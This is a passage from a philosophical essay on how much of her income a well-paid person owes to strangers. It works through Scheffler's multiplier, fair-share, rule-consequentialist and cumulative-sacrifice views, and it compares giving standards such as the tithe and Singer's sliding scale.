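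Someone could avoid Singer's conclusion completely by holding that people have duties not to harm others but no duty to benefit them. On this view, the man who lets the child drown to keep his trousers clean does nothing wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a view doesn't require people to help even when helping requires no sacrifice, so he would do nothing wrong even if he could save the child by pressing a button. A defender of the view can call him callous, but most people think he also violates a duty.

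A defender of Narveson's view might make an exception for easy rescues nearby, because anyone can fall into a pond and everyone gains from such a rule. That rule would save the child, but for a reason that has little to do with the child's need. It would not cover a stranger too poor ever to return the favour. Woollard's account of ownership gives Ana most of the protection Narveson wants for her, without excusing the man at the pond.

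## May people give their own lives and projects extra weight?

Most people who reject Singer's conclusion do not go as far as Narveson. They accept that Ana owes strangers some help, but think she may stop long before she is as poor as the people she helps, because she has her own life to live. This permission would let her keep money that would do more good elsewhere, but it would not make it wrong for a more generous colleague to give the same amount away.

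### Projects and commitments

Bernard Williams (1973) gave an influential early defence of this idea in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Williams argued that happiness mostly comes to people who care about something other than happiness, such as a person, a cause, a career or "the pursuit of danger". He called the deepest of these concerns commitments. A utilitarian has to treat her commitments as one set of satisfactions among all those she could bring about, and drop them whenever other people's satisfactions add up to more. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of someone who has built her life around a project, because her decisions would then come from a calculation that depends mostly on what other people want, and no longer from her own convictions.

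Utilitarians usually answer that they have already counted how miserable he would be without his life's work. Williams thought this missed the point, because someone who can think of his commitment as a quantity of misery to be avoided has more or less given it up already. (One of his examples was George, a chemist whom utilitarians would send to develop weapons he abhors.)

Williams's argument protects less of Ana's money than it may seem to. He accepted that for many projects the utilitarian's answer is "perfectly reasonable", and he distinguished commitments from tastes. Wanting a house by the sea is a taste, unless Ana has built her life around it. She could keep her commitment to her sister on $80,000 a year. His argument also doesn't explain why ordinary leisure is permissible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a morality that merely forbade people to relax would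 seem too demanding, even though hardly anyone's identity depends on an evening of television.

In *Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons*, Betzler (2025) defines a personal project more strictly. A project gives a person reasons to do many different things over time, and to feel hope, pride or regret about how it goes. Someone trying to save the rainforest has reasons to hand out flyers, to negotiate with the Brazilian government and to be angry when big companies get in the way. She also values the project for its own sake, not just for its results. Writing novels or playing chess can be a project in this sense. Making money seldom is, because most people want money for what it buys.

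### Moral saints

Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, asked whether anyone should want to be as morally good as possible, and said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were moral saints. A man who spends all his time healing the sick or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. He cannot approve of all the work that goes into a duck pâté in pastry, since the same work could have helped somebody. He also has to be "very, very nice", and may end up dull. Wolf wondered whether someone who gladly gave up his fishing trips had ever loved fishing, and suspected self-hatred in someone who longed to go but never let himself.

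Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints don't fit Wolf's portrait. St Francis seems more like an eccentric than a man with no personality, and saints like Gandhi have offended people by being very truthful rather than boring them by being very nice. Adams thought that saints more often have an exceptional capacity for joy. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that a joyful saint has time for personal interests such as playing the oboe.

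Wolf concluded that it is not always better to be morally better, so the best moral theory need not describe the best life. She did not conclude that utilitarians were wrong about what morality requires. She even thought it misleading to say that people are "permitted" to live less than perfectly moral lives, because the word implies that they need permission. A mother who could have bought malaria medicine with the money spent on the pâté might think that people do need permission to live this way.

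The good things on Wolf's list also depend more on time and affection than on money. Ana can play the oboe on $80,000 a year. Wolf's argument is therefore a strong reason for her not to give up every evening or live like a refugee, but a much weaker reason to keep the other $100,000.

### A rule for the extra weight

Neither Williams nor Wolf says how much a person may keep. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed a rule. He first considered requiring people to do the most good half of the time and letting them do anything at all for the rest. He rejected this because it would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and would put no limits on the egoist. Instead, he suggested that people may always count their own interests somewhat more heavily than other people's. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, found Scheffler's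 wording garbled and restated the idea with a multiplier, M, which Scheffler later used too. In its simplest form, a person may decline to make a sacrifice if

M × *c* ≥ *b*,

where *c* is how much welfare the sacrifice would cost her and *b* is how much welfare others would gain from it. If M is 10, she may refuse to give up one unit of welfare to produce ten units for other people, but not to produce eleven. She may also make the sacrifice anyway, which would then be supererogatory.

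Scheffler called the mathematical precision "wholly artificial", but he thought that anyone who rejects both egoism and consequentialism probably needs some rough weighting of this kind. Working through an example shows how much depends on the weighting.

Suppose Ana takes the trading job and gives money away in small amounts to many people who live on $1,000 a year. In the logarithmic model, if she is living on *x* dollars a year, giving away one more dollar lowers her well-being by about 1/*x* and raises the recipient's by about 1/1,000. She may stop giving when M × 1/*x* ≥ 1/1,000, which is when she is living on M × $1,000 a year or less.

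| M | Ana may stop when she is living on | By then she has given away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000 | $179,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $170,000 |
| 80 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 180 | $180,000 | nothing |

Even if Ana counted herself ten times as heavily as a stranger, she would be left with only $10,000 a year. To keep her whole salary, she would have to count herself 180 times as heavily.

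These figures depend on the model. If half of every dollar were lost on the way to the recipient, Ana could stop at twice the amounts in the table. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster with income than the logarithm implies, she has to give more. With Layard's estimate of 1.26 for η, she could stop at about $6,200 if M were 10 and about $39,000 if M were 100. If η were only 0.5, she could stop at $100,000 with an M of 10.

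The verdict can also change if Ana decides about the whole $100,000 at once. Suppose her employer lets her sign away all of it or none. If she signs, she would lose ln(180,000/80,000), or about 0.81 units, and other people would gain about 100, which is 123 times as much. (The gain was only 69 when each person received $1,000, because larger gifts have diminishing returns.) If M is 100, she has to sign, although dollar by dollar she could have stopped after giving $80,000. If M is 130, she may refuse to sign, although dollar by dollar she would have had to give $50,000. The results differ because she loses less from giving up the first dollars than the last ones, and a single decision depends only on the average loss per dollar.

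Ana cannot use this to avoid giving, because Scheffler tests each option against every alternative open to the person. The all-or-nothing verdict applies only to someone who really faces an all-or-nothing choice. If Ana can give any amount she likes, keeping everything has to pass the test against giving $50,000. If she gave that much, she would lose about 0.33 units and others would gain 50, about 154 times as much, so she may not keep everything even if M is 130.

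Choosing a value for M is much harder, and a single number may not fit what people believe. Kagan says most people think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But most people also condemn Unger's driver, who lets a man lose his leg to save $5,000 worth of leather seats. If saving a leg does less than half as much good as saving a life, both refusals are permissible under any M large enough to permit the first.

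Some philosophers think M should grow with the size of the sacrifice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you might have to accept a headache if others would gain more than five times as much, but could keep your legs or your life even if they would gain nearly twenty or thirty times as much. This is plausible, but M would have to grow very steeply between $5,000 and $10,000 to fit both reactions. It seems simpler to accept Woollard's view that rescue is a separate and stronger duty. A growing M would not obviously help Ana, since losing each dollar hurts her far less than a headache would.

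### A competing reason or only a permission?

The formula does not explain how Ana's own good manages to excuse her. It might give her a reason that competes with her reason to help others, or it might only give her a permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several theories by what they imply about simple choices, two of which are especially useful. In one, you can have 9 units of good for yourself or give 10 to someone else. In the other, you can have 10 for yourself or give 9 to someone else. Most people think you may choose either option in both cases, but the theories disagree:

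| Theory | 9 for you or 10 for another | 10 for you or 9 for another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two reasons, weighed directly | You must take the 9 | You must take the 10 |
| Two stages (Slote, Portmore) | Either is morally fine, but you ought to take the 9 | Giving is morally fine only if moral reasons ignore your own good |
| Two stages (Harman) | Either is morally fine, but you ought to give the 10 | Giving is morally fine only if moral reasons ignore your own good |
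| Permission only (Hurka and Shubert) | You may do either | You may do either, given a second permission |

The simplest theory has two "requiring" reasons, which make an act required unless something outweighs them. One is to promote everyone's good and the other is to promote your own. If your own good counts ten times as much, your reason to take the 9 easily outweighs your reason to give the other person the 10, so it would be wrong to give it, which is hard to believe. In the second choice, both reasons favour keeping the 10, so it would be wrong to make the sacrifice there too.

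Exact weights also leave people hardly any choice. If Ana's reason to promote her own good were exactly ten times as strong as her impartial reason, she would have to live on exactly $10,000. She would have to give away any dollar above that, because her impartial reason would be stronger, and it would be wrong to give away any dollar below it, because her reason to promote her own good would be stronger. Parfit avoided this by holding that the two reasons have no precise relative weight, so in a range of cases neither is stronger. Hurka and Shubert ask whether people would lose their freedom to choose if reasons turned out to have precise weights. It seems unlikely that Ana's right to buy a boat depends on those weights being imprecise.

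Michael Slote and Douglas Portmore treat a person's own good as a non-moral reason. You weigh it against your moral reasons to find out what you ought to do all things considered, which in the first choice is to take the 9. An act is morally permissible if either all your reasons together or your moral reasons alone favour it, so giving away the 10 is morally permissible even though, all things considered, you ought not to do it. Elizabeth Harman thinks the moral reasons outweigh your own good here, so you ought to give away the 10, but someone who takes the 9 makes only a "morally permissible mistake".

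These theories get the moral verdict right, but they imply that one of the two choices is irrational. Slote's and Portmore's theories imply this about some generous people, and Harman's implies it about some people who keep their money. Neither sort of person seems irrational. Portmore has since proposed judging whole sequences of acts, up to a lifetime. On this view, it can be rational to volunteer at a food bank today and relax tomorrow, or to do the reverse. But he accepts that dying to save two strangers is irrational, and his theory implies the same about planning a saintly life, even though nearly every individual act in it would be rational.

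On the remaining theory, which includes Scheffler's prerogative and Hurka and Shubert's view, you have a permission of a certain strength to pursue your own good. If your permission to pursue one unit of your own good outweighs a duty to produce ten units for others, it also outweighs a duty to produce nine or three. An exact M therefore leaves plenty of choice. If M is 10, Ana may live on $10,000, or on less if she would rather give more. Living on less requires a further permission, to give your own good less weight than other people's, and it is not clear that Scheffler could include one. He thought the prerogative reflects people's extra concern for their own lives, which hardly explains why they may neglect them.

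The main weakness of this theory is that it leaves out any special reason to look after oneself. If Ana never goes to the dentist, she seems foolish, but under this theory her only fault is neglecting one small part of the general good. Betzler would add that people can be at fault for dropping their own projects. If a novelist finished her book and at once stopped caring whether anyone read it, one might wonder whether she had ever valued writing it. Betzler does not consider this a moral fault. A theory of permissions could perhaps include such reasons, but it would then look more like a two-stage theory. Even so, the theory of permissions comes closest to what most people believe about money, which is that Ana may keep some of it and that giving it away would be neither wrong nor stupid.

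### Why should morality allow it?

Kagan's first objection is his complaint that philosophers take the permission for granted, which he thinks holds even of Scheffler's careful defence of it.

Scheffler's own explanation starts from the fact that people care about their projects out of proportion to how much those projects matter impartially, which he calls the independence of the personal point of view. Consequentialists can take account of it by trying to let as many people as possible carry out their plans, and by counting how hard it is for anyone to abandon a plan. But once they have added up these effects, Ana's special concern for her own life has no further bearing on what she may do. A prerogative lets that concern affect what she may do in its own right. Scheffler claims only that this is one reasonable way for morality to reflect what people are like.

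Kagan asks why it is reasonable for people to give their own lives extra weight. If the fact that people do not usually promote the general good were enough to show that they need not, it would also excuse any amount of selfishness. He adds that a limited prerogative does not really free people to act from their personal point of view. Ana may care a thousand times as much about her own life as about a stranger's, but if M is 10, she still has to give away most of her salary. Kagan suggests that Scheffler could have appealed to the value of commitments and close relationships, which might not survive without some freedom of this kind, though he is not sure that this would work. That argument would support Ana's spending evenings with her friends more than it would support her keeping her savings.

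Woollard's argument about ownership at least identifies something people would lose without this permission, namely control of their own bodies, time and belongings. But people can have this control without it covering everything they own. Taxpayers, for example, must give up part of their income but can decide how to use the rest.

Other philosophers appeal to autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life. Seana Shiffrin argues that autonomy requires a wide range of morally acceptable options. If people were morally required to take a particular career and live in a particular place, they would have little chance to exercise choice on anything except moral questions. White (2017), in *The Centrality of One's Own Life*, doubts this argument. He imagines a student who loves literature but becomes a doctor in a poor rural area because she thinks anything else would be selfish. Her choice may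 be hard, but she makes it for reasons she accepts, so it is hardly less free than a choice made out of prudence. Trying to do right also doesn't stop her from thinking about other values, because she has to consider how much family, religion and privacy matter in a life to know what she owes people.

White offers a different argument from autonomy. Suppose the woman in front of you in a cinema queue is short of money. On a view like Scheffler's, you may give your popcorn extra weight when you weigh it against her ticket. White thinks you need not weigh them at all, because she is mainly responsible for how her own life goes. If everyone shared this responsibility equally, one person's decision to sail around the world would change what everybody else had to do. Imposing that on them without giving them a say would be disrespectful, just as it would be rude to go to a baseball game assuming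 a friend will drive you home across town. But if everyone had a say in everyone else's plans, nobody could live by their own judgment.

White's argument explains well why Ana need not pay for a stranger's yacht. It is less convincing about malaria, because a sick child has not chosen an expensive ambition and will need the medicine whatever she later decides to do with her life. The argument therefore seems to excuse Ana from helping mainly when other people's needs depend on their choices, and most of the people her money could help do not have needs of that kind.

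Frances Kamm and Seth Lazar appeal to moral status, arguing that if people always had to do whatever produced the most good, they would matter only as means to that good and not as ends in themselves. Consequentialists can reply, as they can to Rand, that they count Ana's welfare as an end, as much as anybody else's. Kamm and Lazar must also claim that someone who is an end in herself may sometimes refuse to help, which is close to the conclusion they want to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kagan has suspected such proposals of restating the intuition in grander language.

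Garrett Cullity tries to show that a morality that doesn't permit people to give their own lives extra weight undermines itself. He argues that if it is wrong for Ana to spend $1,000 on pleasures, it must also be wrong for the people she gives it to to spend it that way, and nobody has a duty to help others do wrong. Richard Arneson replies that the money does more good in their hands, even if they spend it on the same things. A family living on two dollars a day gains more from buying a radio than Ana would.

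David Sobel has questioned the objection that a moral view can demand too much. A duty to give would require Ana to give up money, but permission to keep it can leave a child without medicine, which is usually a far greater loss. Why does only Ana's loss make a moral view too demanding? The usual answer is that the duty applies to her, so it makes demands only on her. That explains how philosophers use the word "demanding", but it is less clear that it justifies counting only her loss.

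None of these explanations seems conclusive. But Kagan's challenge depends on the assumption that every exception to the duty to do the most good needs a defence, while the duty itself needs none. Someone who finds the permission just as evident as the duty could reject that assumption. Ana has a different problem, because the explanations support giving her own life *some* extra weight, but none comes close to justifying a weight of 180.

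### Killing a rich uncle

Kagan's second objection is that the prerogative would allow far too much. The formula depends only on the sizes of the gain and the loss, and not on whether the person causes the loss or merely lets it happen. So if M is large enough to let a man keep $10,000 when he could spend it on saving a stranger's life, it seems large enough to let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler designed his theory to be less demanding than consequentialism, but it would also permit killings that consequentialism forbids.

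The problem is just as bad for ordinary theft. On the logarithmic model, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone living on $8,000 a year as to someone living on $80,000. If M is 10 and Ana lives on $80,000, she would be allowed to take dollars from nearly everyone she is likely to meet, because anyone living on more than $8,000 would lose no more than ten times what she gained.

In a later essay, Scheffler replied that killing an uncle usually brings horror, shame and the risk of prison along with the money, so giving up the inheritance would be a much smaller loss to the nephew than giving up $10,000 he already had. This is true of most nephews, but the formula would still permit murder by the few who could kill without a qualm and without getting caught. Scheffler thought that even they might not really benefit. He also pointed out that a world in which people routinely killed for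 profit would be far worse than one in which they failed to give to charity. But the formula applies to one act at a time, and no single murder has all those consequences.

His best reply was to change the rule to what he called the "no-harm" version. Under this version, people may give their own interests extra weight only if they do not harm others in pursuing them, except where harming would produce the best outcome overall. One reason he gave for drawing the line at harming is that rules against it are easier to teach and obey than rules that require people to prevent harm. The new version deals with the uncle case, but it still lets people kill one person to save two.

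Most defenders of this permission also accept constraints against harming others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if you may save yourself rather than two strangers, and killing is no worse than letting die, then you may also kill two strangers to save yourself. So anyone who says that people may sometimes do less than the most good must also say that they may not harm others just because it suits them.

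It is not obvious why a burden on Ana should excuse her from helping but not from obeying a constraint. Some philosophers accept that it can excuse her from both. Constraints are stronger than the duty to help, so the burden would rarely be great enough to justify breaking one, but a small lie might be permissible if telling the truth would ruin her. Others think that killing or lying never becomes right because it benefits the person who does it. They have to explain why Ana's own good can justify not helping but cannot justify breaking a constraint, and they have not agreed on an explanation.

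Either way, the permission does little to justify wealth that people gain by harming others. Suppose Ana's firm did deceive its clients, by selling pensioners funds it knew were worthless. Refusing to sell them might cost her $100,000 a year, but that would come nowhere near ruining her, since she already lives well on $80,000. The lost pay would not excuse her selling the funds, just as the lost inheritance would not excuse the nephew. Giving her bonus to a malaria charity wouldn't make the sales acceptable either, unless she rejected constraints and the result really was the best she could achieve.

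If Ana learned about the fraud only later, she would owe the money to the particular people who would not have parted with it had they known the truth. Returning it would not be a sacrifice for strangers, just as returning a stolen bicycle is not generosity. Much therefore depends on what counts as harm. Outbidding a rival firm leaves the rival worse off, but hardly anyone thinks that Ana must hand back the profit. Lending to a factory that poisons a river is harder to classify, and someone who defends a fortune as the reward for minding her own business has to say whether such lending is more like fraud or more like outbidding a rival.

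## Is there a point at which a person has given enough?

Suppose Ana's firm harms nobody, and she can comfortably do without $100,000 a year. She gives $4,000, roughly what it costs to save one child's life, to a charity that provides children with malaria medicine. The next month she still has $96,000 to spare, and another $4,000 would save another child. Her reason for making the first gift applies almost as strongly to the next. She could make twenty-five such gifts a year until she retired, so a duty that seemed modest at first would require her to give away the whole $100,000 each year.

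### One pond after another

Singer's passer-by saves one child and goes home in muddy clothes. Timmerman argues in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015) that people find this case easy because they assume it won't keep happening. In his example, hackers are taking $200 every five minutes from the bank account of a woman called Unlucky Lisa, and they will stop only when she gets to the bank. The bank is across the street, but on the way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Each rescue takes five minutes, and once she enters the bank, all the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

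Singer's principle requires Lisa to keep rescuing children until she has only what she needs to stay healthy. It also never allows her to rebuild her life, because she could always spend her next pay cheque on more rescues. Timmerman thinks that on at least one day in, say, the next eighty years, she is allowed to stop the hackers early enough to afford a trip to the theatre. If he is right, Singer's principle is false, since a play is not nearly as important as a child's life.

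Singer distrusts people's reactions to particular cases, so he could dismiss their reaction to this one. Timmerman replies that Singer would then also have to dismiss their reaction to the single pond. Singer could still rely on the principle itself, which he finds convincing without the pond examples, but that won't persuade people who don't find it convincing on its own.

Timmerman's case is a weaker defence of Ana than of Lisa. The ponds take up Lisa's days as well as her money, while a standing order would take up none of Ana's time. Lisa also has only one evening out in eighty years. Timmerman deliberately doesn't say how many children Lisa must save, though he is inclined to think it is a great many. He concludes that people in rich countries should give whatever they would have to give in her position. So there is probably a point at which Ana may stop giving, but the case doesn't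 show where it is.

### Why a fixed ratio sets no limit

Even with Scheffler's multiplier, M, Lisa can be required to give up a lot in total. If M is 10, she may refuse to help unless others would gain more than ten times what she would lose. Suppose she loses one unit of welfare by rescuing a child, and the child gains a hundred. She must carry out the rescue. After fifty such rescues, she has lost fifty units and the children have gained 5,000, so the ratio is still a hundred to one.

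Applying the rule to her whole life instead makes no difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if every act in a series satisfies the ratio, so does the series, because if *b* > M × *c* for each rescue, the sum of the *b*s is greater than M times the sum of the *c*s. Lisa would eventually become so poor that losing another $200 hurt her much more, and under the ratio she would no longer have to give. But by then she would have lost most of what she had, just as Ana, with an M of 10, could stop only when she was living on $10,000 a year.

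A cap on total sacrifice would set a limit. But if nobody had to give away more than a tenth of their lifetime earnings, someone who had reached the cap could let a child drown rather than spend $1, which is very hard to accept. Perhaps nobody ever gives so much that they may refuse every further sacrifice, however small.

### Kant's latitude

Kant classed helping others as an imperfect duty. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make a false promise, requires or forbids particular acts. An imperfect duty requires people to adopt an end, in this case other people's happiness, but leaves them some latitude about when and how much to act on it. Lisa could therefore go straight to the bank on some days, as long as she helped others a reasonable amount over the years.

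This freedom seems wrong when a child is drowning in a pond. If a man could save the child just by reaching out an arm, having already saved another child would be no excuse for refusing. Robert Noggle and Karen Stohr, who defend imperfect duties, reply that someone who refuses to help when it takes almost no sacrifice hasn't really adopted other people's happiness as an end. But then, according to the encyclopedia, it is mainly the size of the sacrifice, not latitude, that excuses people from helping. Kantians could also follow Violetta Igneski and treat emergency rescue as a separate duty, while keeping latitude for donations.

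Adopting an end does rule some things out. If Ana spent the extra $100,000 on herself every year for forty years and gave $50 each Christmas, it would be hard to believe that other people's happiness was one of her ends, just as it is hard to believe that someone who never exercises is trying to get fit. The case is much less clear if she gave $5,000 or $20,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes a continuum from strict obligations, such as helping the injured person in the next seat after a car crash, to heroic sacrifices that nobody is at fault for failing to make. Ana's donations lie somewhere in between, and Kant gives her little help in working out where.

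Schroeder, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, says there is virtually no agreement about what imperfect duties are. He proposes that groups, rather than individuals, hold them. If affluent people owe help together, each has some latitude, but the group must make sure that enough help arrives. Ana would then need to know how much of that help should come from her.

### A fair share

Liam Murphy argues that a person owes only her fair share. Noggle's *Give Till It Hurts?* (2009) explains Murphy's "compliance condition", under which a principle of beneficence may not require more of people when others fail to comply than it would if everyone complied. Murphy objects that utilitarianism is unfair because it makes those who do their part take on other people's parts too. He is less concerned with making morality easier, and in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) he argues that people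 who call utilitarianism too demanding are doing little more than affirming the status quo.

Ana's share depends on what the shared task costs. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that cash transfers could cut extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population for $304 billion a year. That is much more than the total amount by which people fall below the poverty line, because no government knows exactly who is poor. Governments have to go by signs such as what people's houses are made of, so they pay some people too much and pay others who need nothing. In the 34 countries studied, this made the transfers cost four times as much as they would have with perfect information. Even so, $304 billion is only 0.47% of the combined national income of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and about an eighth of what the world spends on alcoholic drinks.

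If Ana's $180,000 after tax is about $250,000 before tax, 0.47% of it comes to roughly $1,200 a year. This estimate uses a poverty line of $2.15 a day. With the newer line of $3.00, the cost in the countries studied was 64% higher, which would raise her share to about $1,900. Many people seem willing to pay that kind of amount. In a survey in early 2026, 59.5% of respondents in nine OECD countries said they would donate 0.5% of their income if everyone in rich countries doing so would be enough to eliminate extreme poverty. (Saying so costs nothing, of course.)

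But Murphy's principle can also apply to larger tasks than ending extreme poverty. If the shared task is to do as much good as possible, a person's share is whatever she would have to give if everyone did as much good as they could. The average person in the world consumes about $8,000 a year. If money did the most good when divided equally, and people kept working just as hard, everyone would end up with about $8,000 and Ana's share would be $172,000. In reality people would work less, so her share would be smaller, though probably still very large. Murphy's view therefore seems undemanding only if we assume the task is fairly small.

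Murphy's view also gives strange results when somebody refuses to help. Suppose you and another passer-by could save a person's life for $20, and you offer your $10 but he won't pay his. On Murphy's view you have no duty to pay the whole $20, even though the person will die if you don't. In *The Life You Can Save* (2022), Singer imagines ten adults who arrive at a pond where ten children are drowning. Five of the adults rescue one child each, and the other five walk on. Murphy's view would require the rescuers to go back for the remaining children if the other five had been rocks, but it doesn't require this when the other five are people who ought to have helped.

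Murphy accepts this result, but says that someone who left the second child to drown would have an "appalling character". That is true, but it seems to miss the main problem, which is that a child has died whom somebody could easily have saved.

*Fairness and Fair Shares* (Horton, 2011) offers a better way to use Murphy's idea. Murphy denies that asking people to do more than their share is unfair in the standard sense, since it treats everyone alike. Horton compares this to a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work and then demands a second month. The warden can't defend himself by saying that he treats every prisoner this way. Horton therefore thinks asking people to take up the slack is unfair, but that other considerations can outweigh the unfairness. The unfairness objection is weak when the extra cost is $10 and stronger when the cost is large.

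That seems right, and it means Ana can reasonably complain that she has to give more because her colleagues give nothing. But the complaint is weak while she is giving up money she can comfortably do without. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who largely agrees with Murphy, says he cannot be required to "derail" his life to make up for other people's failures, but living on $80,000 would not derail Ana's life.

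### The best rule for nearly everyone

Brad Hooker asks which set of rules would have the best consequences if about 90% of people internalized it, which is not the same as obeying it. A rule requiring people to give away nearly everything would take enormous effort to teach, and many people would break it anyway. Hooker counts both facts against the rule, so his view probably requires people to give less than Singer's does.

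Hooker also directly answers the problem of repetition. The rule he favours requires people to help those in greater need even if their sacrifices "add up to a significant cost", but it does not require them to go beyond that. Because he counts all their sacrifices together, Lisa would not have to give up everything in small steps. According to Singer, Hooker thinks that someone who regularly gives a little money or time to charity would meet this standard. A separate rule could require easy rescues, since a society whose members walked past drowning children would surely be worse. Hooker could then avoid the case of the person who has reached a cap and won't spend $1.

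It is hard to say how much the best rule would require Ana to give. If 90% of people in OECD countries gave 1% of their income, they would raise about $580 billion a year, nearly twice the estimated cost of ending extreme poverty at the lower line. A 1% rule would cost Ana $2,500. But a stricter rule might do more good even if people often broke it. If people kept a 10% rule 30% of the time, they would give 3% of their income on average, compared with 1.6% if they kept a 2% rule 80% of the time.

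The more serious difficulty is that Ana doesn't live in a society where 90% of people have internalized the rule. If she gives 1% because that would be enough in such a society, children will go without medicine she could have paid for. Hooker's view shares this weakness with Murphy's. It is odd to decide what Ana owes actual children by asking how many of them other people would have helped if they had behaved better.

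### Goods worth helping others to have

Garrett Cullity's argument that a completely impartial morality undermines itself also suggests a limit to what a person must give. If Ana has a duty to help strangers have lives with friendship and music, she must be allowed to have some of these goods herself.

Arneson replies that the money still does more good for poorer people. This reply depends on the difference between what is right and what is good. A man who sneaks into a concert without paying may act wrongly, but if he enjoys the music, the enjoyment is still good for him. Similarly, friendship and music would be good in the stranger's life even if the stranger ought to have given the money to someone poorer, so Ana can have a duty to provide them. This seems correct, since doctors have a duty to treat their patients whether or not they approve of how those patients will spend the rest of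 their lives.

Cullity's limit may still be sensible, even if this argument for it fails. He thinks people should keep giving until further gifts would undermine their pursuit of "intrinsically life-enhancing goods", such as friendship, musical talent and taking part in community life. For most goods, they should choose a cheaper alternative unless it would be substantially worse for them. Only goods that involve a person's deepest commitments, such as friendship and integrity, are exempt. Richard Miller's standard is more relaxed. He thinks people may pursue the worthwhile goals to which they are securely attached, which can justify buying the occasional stylish outfit or a better than minimal stereo.

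Singer thinks even a music lover's good stereo is hard to defend while children are dying of diseases that cost little to prevent. But Cullity's standard is already very demanding for someone on Ana's salary. She can have friends, play an instrument and help run the local sailing club on $80,000 a year. Cullity would have her give away most or all of the extra $100,000, unless the house by the sea would add something that a rented cottage in August could not.

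### A permission that grows

Theron Pummer deals with repetition by letting past sacrifices affect what a person must do next. A loss that would not excuse Lisa on her first day may excuse her after she has already lost a great deal. On this view, the multiplier M rises as her sacrifices add up.

For example, suppose M starts at 10 and rises by one for each unit of welfare that Lisa has given up. She keeps meeting children she can save by giving up one unit each, and each child gains a hundred. After ninety rescues M has reached 100, so she may stop. But if she could save the next child just by getting her sleeve wet, losing a hundredth of a unit, the child would gain 10,000 times what she lost, and she would still have to do it. Pummer's view thus limits the large sacrifices people must make, but still requires them to spend $1 to save a life. M can't keep rising forever, though, or eventually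 Lisa could refuse to save a child just to keep her sleeve dry.

Suppose M starts at 100 for Ana. On the logarithmic model, she may then live on $100,000 a year and has to give away the other $80,000. If M rises to 150 after ten years of giving, she may live on $150,000 and has to give away $30,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how her giving could taper off instead of stopping on a particular day.

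The encyclopedia suggests that the reverse is also true. If Ana has kept nearly everything for twenty years when she ought to have given much of it away, her permission may be weaker than other people's. She might then have to help someone who would gain only nine times what she lost, while a more generous colleague could refuse. This may be why many people who spent their careers working mostly for themselves want to "give back" when they retire. There should be a limit to this too, because even a very selfish person need not die to save two strangers.

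The child in the ninety-first pond needs help just as badly as the child in the first and has done nothing to deserve less of it, but this objection applies to any view that lets Lisa stop before she is destitute. Pummer can say that the last child matters as much as the first, and that Lisa's past sacrifices give her a stronger justification for stopping. A more practical problem is that Pummer also counts sacrifices that a person *will* make. Ana could keep everything at thirty because she plans to be generous at sixty, and by the time anyone found out that she had changed her mind, it would be too late for the children she could have helped.

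Of the five answers, Pummer's seems the most plausible, because it makes what Ana must do depend on how much the next gift would cost her, how much good it would do and how much she has already given. But it leaves open where M starts and how fast it rises.

### A tenth of income or a sliding scale

People deciding how much to set aside each month usually want a number. The best-known is a tenth, the traditional Jewish and Christian tithe. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* asks people to commit publicly to giving at least 10% of their income, until they retire, to the organisations they believe can do the most good with it. By August 2026, 11,153 people had signed, though that figure doesn't show how many keep giving. Ana would owe $18,000 a year if she counted her pay after tax, or $25,000 before tax. Giving What We Can also offers a Further Pledge, in which people choose an allowance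 and give away everything above it. Only 22 people have taken it. With an allowance of $80,000, Ana would give away the $100,000 she can do without.

In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer proposes a scale that works like income tax brackets. It starts with people who earn $40,000 before tax, after certain deductions. The rate is 1% on income up to $81,000, 5% from there to $140,000, and 10% from there to $320,000. The rates go on rising to 50% of income above $53 million. If Ana had no deductions, the scale would ask her for

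1% × $81,000 + 5% × $59,000 + 10% × $110,000 = $14,760.

If she worked at the laboratory instead and earned about $105,000 before tax, she would give only about $2,000 under Singer's scale. A tenth of her $80,000 after tax would be $8,000. People with ordinary salaries would therefore give much more under the tithe than under Singer's scale, while the very rich would give much less. Singer calculates that if affluent people everywhere gave at roughly the rates in his scale, they would raise about $1.3 trillion a year, more than four times the $304 billion estimate.

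Kant and Hooker don't provide a definite figure for Ana, but one can estimate what the other standards would ask of her on the trading salary:

| Standard | Ana's gifts each year |
| --- | --- |
| Murphy, if the task is ending extreme poverty | about $1,200 to $1,900 |
| Singer's sliding scale | about $15,000 |
| The 10% pledge | $18,000 to $25,000 |
| Pummer, if M starts at 100 | $80,000 at first, then less |
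| Cullity | most or all of $100,000 |
| The Further Pledge, with an $80,000 allowance | $100,000 |
| Murphy, if the task is doing the most good | up to $172,000 |

Singer admits that the rates on his scale are far lower than his argument requires. He chose rates he thought many people would accept, because a standard that hardly anyone follows raises little money. He would publicly praise someone who gave much more than most people in her position, even if she could have given more. But he doesn't think people can use the public standard to excuse themselves from giving more. When Ana decides how much of her own money to give, she can't say that human nature prevents her from giving more, because she is free to do so.

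A defender of the tithe could answer that people need a standard they can meet, and that someone who has met it should be able to stop worrying. This is a good reason not to blame a teacher who gives a tenth of a modest salary. It is a weaker defence for Ana, who after giving $25,000 would still have at least $155,000 a year, nearly twice what she already lives well on.

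## Does earning money already repay others?

The tithe and Singer's sliding scale count only what Ana gives away. Many people with good salaries would say this leaves out most of what they do for others. Ana's firm pays her because its clients want what it sells, so perhaps she has already done her part by doing her job.

### Pay as a sign of service

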